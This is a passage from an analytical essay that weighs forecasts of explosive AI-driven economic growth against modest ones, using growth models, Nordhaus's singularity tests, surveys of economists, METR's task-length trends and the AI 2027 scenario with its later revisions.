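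They then considered nine objections and judged five "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land, slow automation, AI too unreliable to deploy, and official statistics that miss the growth. They judged the other four "very unlikely" to do so: unexpectedly difficult research, people's preference for human service, the record of earlier technologies, and physical limits.

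Regulation seems to deserve more weight than they gave it. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, and that smugglers defeated both bans. That shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence of whether a government can restrict its use at home, as many have done with nuclear power. Davidson answers that one country without such restrictions could be enough. But that country would have to be large, or become large very quickly, before its growth could raise the world's to 30%.

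Nine weak objections can together make a strong case against explosive growth. If "unlikely" means a 15% chance and "very unlikely" means 5%, and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is only about 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to be correlated, which makes it more likely that all of them fail. They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

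### Steady growth, physical limits and the lack of precedent

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, cars and computers arrived in that time without producing a lasting acceleration, so a forecaster who treats AI as another technology of this kind should expect the same. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a starting point for technologies in general, and say that even cheap fusion power would probably not cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI because labour is the most important input that investment can't currently increase, and AI, unlike the earlier technologies, could change that.

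Davidson uses the example of a cheese sandwich to explain why earlier automation had so little effect. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person still puts them together, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person works. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect from AI that can do almost everything, but a much weaker one if AI can do only most things. The central calculation in the more modest forecasts is how much a few remaining human tasks would slow growth.

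Physical limits will certainly stop growth eventually. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people use about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and have built on about 1.5% of its habitable land. If energy use had to rise in step with output, growth of 30% a year would reach the limit in about 26 years. If built-up land had to keep pace, it would run out in about 16. These limits leave room for a decade or two of explosive growth, but not a century. Shortages that appear sooner are a more serious worry. From the historical record, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster. They lowered that estimate after looking at particular inputs, which is reasonable but assumes they considered the right ones.

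No country has sustained growth of much more than 10% a year, and China reached that rate partly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson replies that ruling out faster growth because it is unprecedented would have been wrong in the past. In the data Davidson used, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Like the rest of the long-run record, this shows only that past growth rates don't set a ceiling, so a reason to expect another increase has to come from growth theory.

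Most of that theory is established economics. Many people can use an idea at once, research has become harder, and an economy with increasing returns will accelerate if money can buy more of every important input. Economists have less evidence that the measured returns would stay the same in an economy of machines, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. The argument also depends on a technological assumption, that AI will be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at a competitive cost. Davidson judged how likely this was from surveys of AI researchers, Cotra's model and comparisons with earlier technologies. Growth theory is therefore good evidence that such machines would speed up growth, but not that they will arrive by any particular date.

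### Nordhaus's tests

If an explosion were approaching, signs of it should appear in economic statistics before growth reached 30%. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for them in American data. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy and make growth rise rapidly. By Davidson's count he ran seven tests, of which five failed. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum's summary of the paper, describes six of them:

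| Expected sign | Why it should appear | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Faster improvement is the core of a singularity | Failed: it was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Machines do nearly all the work, so their owners receive nearly all the income | Passed: rising by about 0.5% a year |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Better technology makes machines easier to produce | Failed: prices fell slowly, except for computers |
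| Capital grows faster than output | The economy accumulates machines to do the work of people | Failed: it fell slightly relative to output |
| Computers and software dominate the capital stock | They do most of the new work | Passed: their share was rising slowly |
| Wages accelerate | Each remaining worker has more and more machines to work with | Failed: wage growth was slowing |

If the two trends that passed continue, the singularity would arrive around 2100 or later. The forum summary gives roughly a hundred years based on the trend in capital's share of income, and longer based on the trend in computers and software.

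These dates are much weaker evidence than the failed tests, because a new kind of capital's share of the total doesn't usually grow in a straight line. Suppose computers and software make up 10% of all capital and grow 20% a year faster than the rest. Their share rises by less than two percentage points in the first year, so a straight line would put them at 90% in about 45 years, but they would reach it in 24. The data also ended in 2014, before the recent growth of AI, and Nordhaus called the conclusion tentative. Davidson took the results as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040, but barely changed the estimate for the second half of the century. That seems about right, since nobody knows how many years ahead such statistics would show the change.

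### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* now runs similar tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of computers and software in the capital stock. The lab dropped the test of whether capital grows faster than output, because an economy run by very productive machines might eventually get more output from each unit of capital. The failure of that test in Nordhaus's results may therefore not have been evidence against a singularity.

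On 1 July 2026, the tracker showed no decisive evidence of transformation:

| Evidence for transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; energy consumption; capital's share of spending on electronics, traced through the supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; electricity generation; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research |
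| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |

Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. To rate an indicator, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate how far it might drift from its 2010 level by chance. A value higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and a value higher than 95% counts as strong evidence.

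If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators should reach at least the "mild" level by chance, and six did. But the test compares each indicator with a flat line, so a trend that simply continues can score highly. Both "strong" indicators have been rising since before the recent AI boom. Their rise fits a slow shift from labour to capital at least as well as it fits an approaching growth explosion, and the three measures of growth itself show no break.

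The supply-chain indicators come closest to testing Davidson's mechanism. They trace each dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers and measure the share that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without human labour, the feedback loop that explosive growth requires. In electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. A sustained rise in either would be much better evidence for Davidson's forecast than further growth in software spending.

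## Forecasts of modest growth from the same economics

The growth explosion in Davidson's models depends on AI doing nearly every kind of work. If AI does only part of it, the same economics implies much slower growth. Some economists reach a modest forecast by adding up how much of the economy AI can make cheaper. Others expect AI to become very capable, but argue that the work it can't do will limit total output, or that businesses will take decades to reorganise around it.

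### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year, the lowest figure on Cunningham's list, comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The method is mostly multiplication. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy as a whole saves that percentage times the share of all costs that those tasks represent. Economists call this Hulten's theorem, and it works well for small changes. Acemoglu used four inputs:

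| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | about 20% | Ratings of what language models such as GPT-4 could help with |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Experiments with AI assistants for writing (40%) and customer support (14%) |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | just over half | Industry statistics |

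The first two inputs give tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy, and the last two give an average saving of about 14% on them. The gain in total factor productivity over ten years is then

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%,

or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the total to less than 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge, and AI would probably save less on harder ones.

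These inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023. The computer-vision study assumed that a firm would often have to pay for a system built for one job, whereas a single language model can do many jobs. In the experiments, an AI assistant helped people with their work, but AI systems can now finish long programming jobs by themselves. A forecast for 2034 needed to estimate how much the technology would improve, and this one largely left that out.

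Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate errors in each can compound into a large one. Suppose AI can affect tasks that make up 40% of the economy, half of those tasks are worth automating, and the average saving is 28%. The ten-year gain is then 5.6%, more than eight times Acemoglu's estimate. That is a little over half a point a year, close to what Aghion and Bunel got from the same formula and to the 0.65 points that, by an estimate Karger and colleagues cite, the computer boom added to annual productivity growth in the late 1990s. Acemoglu's number is therefore probably several times too low, but the corrected forecast is still for modest rather than explosive growth.

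This formula can't produce explosive growth because it has no feedback. Acemoglu thought AI was unlikely to transform scientific research within ten years and left that possibility out, while Davidson's results depend on it. Acemoglu's estimate will also be hard to confirm, because American total factor productivity has recently grown by about 1% a year, and an extra 0.07 points would be indistinguishable from ordinary yearly variation.

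### Weak links

Charles Jones, who introduced the research equation that Davidson used, allows for far more capable machines. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he asks what would happen if AI and robots could do every task a person can. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but expects "weak links" to delay it. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

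The idea goes back to a theory that Michael Kremer published in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Cold weather had made the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the shuttle's rockets, too brittle to work, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for it. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, applies the idea to AI and concludes that economic growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on whatever else limits production.

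Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this with the CES formula that Hanson used to join his growth modes. Suppose AI does a share s of all tasks and produces a quantity a of each, while people produce a quantity b of each of the others. Total output is

Y = [s × a^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

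With σ = 0.5 and half of the tasks automated, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b).

At the start a and b are both 1, so Y is 1. If AI provides an unlimited supply of its half of the tasks, a becomes infinite and 0.5/a falls to zero. Output then only doubles, to 1/0.5, or 2.

The result depends heavily on both σ and the share of tasks that become free:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
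|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% higher | 2% higher |
| 50% | 19% higher | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Jones's article gives the 19% figure for a case in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. That figure matches an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to him. But in slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones says that free software would make the economy 2% richer because software is 2% of GDP. The formula gives that result for an elasticity of 0.5. At that elasticity, automating all cognitive labour would double output, so the two illustrations seem to use different elasticities.

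There is little direct evidence for either value. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Erdil and Besiroglu object that many bottleneck arguments may need a lower elasticity than economists usually find. A partial answer from Jones and Tonetti is that the measured figure also reflects firms handing tasks over to machines, so it can differ from the elasticity between the tasks themselves. This leaves 0.2 possible but unconfirmed.

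An estimate by Matthew Barnett shows how much depends on this number. Barnett classified about 34% of tasks as ones that people can do remotely and calculated the effect of making the remote workforce a thousand times larger. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, output would rise 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. Barnett estimated the elasticity using the shift to working from home during the pandemic. That shift is good evidence of how well people can do the same job from home, but not of how well extra remote work can replace nursing or construction.

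The calculation that output would double also assumes that the amount of other work stays fixed. If everyone who lost a cognitive job could do one of the remaining tasks, the economy would get twice as much of those tasks, and total output would double again, to four times its starting level with σ = 0.5 and 2.4 times with σ = 0.2. Accountants can't become electricians overnight, and electricians need tools and materials. Over a few decades, though, young people would train for different jobs, so the 19% gain with σ = 0.2 looks more like a short-run effect than a lasting limit.

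The limit disappears if AI can do every task. Bayesian Investor replies to Jones that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The mathematics supports this, although land and natural resources would remain scarce. Jones accepts the point, and says in his slides that growth could "explode — but slowly". They still disagree, mainly about when machines will take over the last tasks. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by then.

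Erdil and Besiroglu point out that partial automation could also raise growth a great deal for a while. If 90% of tasks became free over twenty years and σ were 0.5, output would rise tenfold, adding about 12 percentage points to annual growth over that period. With σ = 0.2, it would add about 3.

### How fast tasks are automated

Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate the pace of automation from American data. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines, because when machines improve only on a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that improve slowly soon limit total output. They estimate that 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950.

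They then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If instead the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously economists take weak links. But both simulations include weak links, and their results differ because tasks move to machines at different speeds.

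That speed is the least certain part of the model. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". In the January 2026 draft, they put the machines' advantage at five points a year or more, but by March they had lowered it to three or more. In the January draft, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

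The same draft compared a future in which growth explodes with one in which a few human tasks hold it back permanently. Output per person looked remarkably similar in both for the next 75 years. If the model is right, several decades of modest growth would be very weak evidence against an eventual explosion.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues asked people what growth they would expect if AI became very capable. Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. In all three, AI counts as able to do a task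 only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

The median forecasts for annual growth under rapid progress were:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | Range for 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Proven forecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The range runs from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast. Even the top of the AI specialists' range is less than a third of the way to explosive growth.

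The economists expected labour productivity to grow by 4% a year, about double the current rate. This is higher than their figure of 3.5% because they also expected labour-force participation to fall from about 62% of adults to 55% by 2050, so fewer people would be producing the output. Their forecast for 2050 is modest compared with Davidson's, but it would still be a major break with recent decades.

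It also assumes slow adoption. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. More than a third of work would still be done without it two decades after machines became better than people at most tasks. This is a strong assumption, though it could be right if customers insist on human service or governments restrict AI. It probably explains much of the difference from models in which firms use any machine that is cheaper than a worker.

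More agreement about AI capabilities would do little to bring the economists' forecasts together. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounted for 19% of the total spread in their forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about capabilities. Economic effects were also by far the larger of the two sources of disagreement about growth to 2030.

The historical growth rates on the survey screen may also have kept the answers too close to the past. In February 2026 another panel gave higher odds of rapid progress but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Anchoring on those rates could explain this, but so could a firm belief that how widely AI is adopted matters more than what it can do. Hiding the historical data from half of the respondents would help to distinguish the two explanations.

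It is also unclear how well the sample represents the profession. About 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists in the sample came from the survey's group of especially well-known economists. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, but could not correct for economists who declined because they found the scenarios implausible.

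### The argument from slow adoption

Economists who expected little extra growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption. The best-known historical case comes from the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David noted that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened. Many factory owners had put a large electric motor where the steam engine had been. The motor turned the same long shafts and belts, so the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them.

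The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done and build lighter, single-storey factories. But this meant replacing buildings that were still usable and learning new ways to organise production. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

David's history is good evidence for a delay, but it does not show that the eventual effect will be small. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and David attributed about half of that rise to electric motors. A similar rise across the whole economy would more than double its growth rate. AI may spread faster than electric motors did because much of it runs on computers and networks that businesses already have.

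How long the effect lasts depends on the type of invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a technology that raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Its examples of technologies with longer-lasting effects are the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which made research easier. Economists who cite electrification as a reason for modest forecasts are therefore comparing AI with a technology that had unusually large effects.

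Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the adoption argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, adopting those products, and reorganising institutions around them. Methods can improve within months while the later stages take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a hospital program for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised.

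That is a strong argument against a rapid transformation of hospitals, schools and courts, but a much weaker one against rapid progress inside AI companies, which can use a new system as soon as they have built it, without customers' permission. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start because they have no old habits to change.

Slow adoption is a better basis for a modest forecast than Acemoglu's calculation because it doesn't require AI to stay as it was in 2023. But it is harder to test, because any advance in AI that leaves growth unchanged can count as another case of slow adoption.

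### Adoption and productivity so far

Generative AI has reached workers much faster than electric motors reached factories. By late 2025, about three years after the release of ChatGPT, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, according to a tracker cited in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use it. The 2024 estimate in Karger and colleagues' survey was that generative AI assisted with only 3.35% of working hours. If it raised output in those hours by 30%, total output would rise by 1%. At the economists' median forecast of 10% of working hours by 2030, the gain would be 3%.

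Productivity growth shows no clear acceleration. Karger and colleagues put annual growth in American labour productivity at 1.94% in 2025, and the Stanford tracker's rating for the same measure was neutral in July 2026. A rise would not necessarily be due to AI. The Nightly notes that tighter immigration policy had already lifted average productivity by removing many workers from less productive sectors such as farming.

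Evidence from the labour market is also mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers, but the fall was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI, so something else may explain at least part of the decline.

Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate that the American AI economy is growing by about 2,000% a year, according to the newsletter Import AI's description of their paper. They say conventional GDP statistics largely miss this growth. Falling prices can produce such a gap. If people use 21 times as much of something while its price falls by 95%, their spending on it barely changes. Jones's slides show a similar pattern for information technology, which has remained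 below 5% of the economy since 1985 despite enormous growth in computing power.

Investment data point to much larger effects. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how productive AI would have to become to justify what companies are spending on it. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The forecast is about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. To justify the investment, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add about five percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030, or more than one point a year, and further advances could bring the total to 58 percentage points.

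These figures show what investors would have to believe, not what will happen. Telecommunications companies also invested heavily in the 1990s, and many lost money. The spending also affects GDP before anyone knows whether it will pay off. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American growth in the year to the end of 2025. Faster growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

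### The burden of proof

Economists reasonably ask anyone who predicts explosive growth to explain why AI should break a pattern that has lasted 150 years. For the next few years, that pattern is the best evidence available, and productivity figures so far are consistent with it, so a forecast of 2.5% growth to 2030 needs much less support than a forecast of 30%.

The same record gives far less support to a forecast of 3.5% growth in a world where machines surpass people at most tasks, because no such world has existed. That forecast depends on assumptions about adoption or about how well tasks can replace one another, which are no better established than Davidson's assumption that the returns to research will stay the same when machines do it. An economist who rejects forecasts of explosive growth because their inputs are speculative should be just as doubtful of an estimate that depends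 on an elasticity of 0.2.

Modest forecasts should also come with a result that would count against them, as Nordhaus's tests do for a singularity. The weak-links formula provides one. When tasks are hard to replace, the abundant ones become cheap and most income goes to the scarce ones. In the example with σ = 0.5, if AI produces ten times as much of its half of the tasks, its share of income falls from 50% to about 9%. If customers instead spend a rapidly growing share of their income on AI while its price keeps falling, either AI is taking over new tasks quickly or it can replace other work more easily than Jones assumes. Wachter and Wachter's scenarios put AI's share of the economy between 8% and 39% by 2030, so a few more years of sales figures may be enough to test the modest forecasts. Those figures should exclude what AI companies spend on building data centres.

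## AI 2027 and the extrapolation of task length

Growth theory doesn't predict when AI will be able to do nearly all human work. Many forecasters now estimate that date from an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. A month later, *AI 2027* used it as the starting point for a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and produce superintelligence by about the end of 2027.

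METR has people with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. The length of a task is the average time of those who finish it, or an estimate if nobody does. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results. In essence,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. If h is one hour and b is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If b is 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks of less than four minutes. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for an hour, since it may finish much faster than a person would.

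### Seven months or 3.6

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

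Over the 20 months between those dates, the slower rate would have turned one hour into about seven, and the faster rate into 47. Growth from one hour to 27 is a doubling every 4.2 months, which is much closer to the faster rate. But this calculation treats the two measurements as if they came from the same test.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows how much a change of tasks can affect the estimates. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

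The starting date matters even more. With the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Progress had probably sped up by 2024, and the first published trend averaged that faster growth with five slower years. The drop from seven months to 3.6 therefore doesn't show that progress sped up after March 2025.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made their progress look faster than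 it was. Growth was still fast afterwards. In METR's January estimates, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error of plausible size could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the November growth rate, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. The trend could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then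 look shorter than they are.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already seemed too low, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. That estimate had a wide 95% range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. The 27 hours reported in November is close to Cotra's January forecast, but the tasks had changed again, so it is hard to tell whether that forecast or the March revision was better.

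### From task length to an automated coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the trend into a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the story, the company's AI matches the best human programmers in early 2027, takes over AI research during the summer and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year. The scenario had to be specific to be testable. The authors later stressed that 2027 was only the most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later.

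The trend alone would not have produced that date. The argument also needed four other steps:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons double every few months | Measurement |
| Each doubling takes less time than the one before | Assumption, with some support from faster growth since 2024 |
| An AI with a long enough horizon can replace programmers | Judgement about how long is enough |
| Automated programmers and researchers multiply the pace of research | Judgement, informed by feedback from experts |
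| Faster research produces superintelligence within months | Assumption about the returns to research |

The scenario expresses the fourth step as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 4 means a company improves its algorithms four times as fast as its human researchers would without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 that March, once AI does nearly all the programming. By September it is 50, so a year of algorithmic progress takes about a week.

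These multipliers don't apply to computing power, which still grows at its own pace. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half of normal progress, a multiplier of 4 makes AI improve 2.5 times as fast, and a multiplier of 50 about 25 times as fast. No measurement available in 2025 was relevant to the jump from 4 to 50. That jump depends on AI gaining the judgement to choose good experiments, which software tasks with clear instructions barely test, and on returns to research that economists still can't estimate precisely.

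### The built-in acceleration

In June 2025 the writer titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind the scenario. Its main target was the assumption that doublings keep getting faster. In the accelerating version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes d months, all the doublings together, including the first, take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d months.

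With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. A comparison with steady growth shows how little the starting point matters. Suppose an AI needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, to replace programmers:

| Horizon today | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
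|---|---|---|
| One hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| One minute | 76 months | 37 months |
| One second | 103 months | 41 months |

An AI that could do only one-second tasks would be just ten months behind one that could do one-hour tasks. The forecast date therefore depends very little on the measured horizon, which is the best-supported part of the argument, and a great deal on the assumed 10%.

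AI 2027 gives two arguments for expecting growth in task length to accelerate. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. An AI that could do everything people can would also have no finite horizon, so the curve must shoot upward at some point if such an AI is ever built. These are reasonable arguments that growth will eventually speed up, but they don't support any particular rate or show that the speed-up has started. The simulations also included steady exponential growth, so the assumed acceleration did not determine every result, though it largely determined the early ones.

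In reply, the forecasters accepted some of the criticisms, defended the idea of acceleration and revised the model. They also admitted that a widely shared graph of the forecast contained an error. More than a year later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded most of titotal's point by naming two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. The first is that nobody knows which horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates.

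### Revised models and dates

The AI 2027 team replaced its original model at the end of 2025 and has changed its forecast dates several times since. Many of these forecasts concern an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons for the change. METR had changed its task set, new models had done well, and the forecasters now thought that horizons were doubling every four months or so instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

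The last change was a judgement, prompted by how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the change brought the date forward by roughly six months. Good evidence about AI can legitimately change such a judgement, but here the same model influenced the forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through the forecasters' opinion of how long a horizon was necessary.

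In August the authors also began to forecast from AI companies' revenue and from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and four doublings of that gain would make them nine times as fast. Uplift is closer than task length to what the forecast is about, but companies often have to measure it by their engineers' own impressions.

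The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant an AI system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

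Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027.

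That date deserves little weight. A model that gave the present such a low probability may have the wrong structure, and discarding the failed simulations can't correct that. The authors' simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028, don't depend on the full model, although some use companies' own reports of how much AI helps. To their credit, the authors published the failure and several possible explanations for it.

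### The scenario against events

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at more data.

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
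|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph, which most readers had seen.

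The overall score also depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave 58% to 66%, while the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. It is reassuring that they chose the less flattering method, but they were still evaluating their own work. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential forecasting models and compare them with outcomes, as they would with models in climate science or economics.

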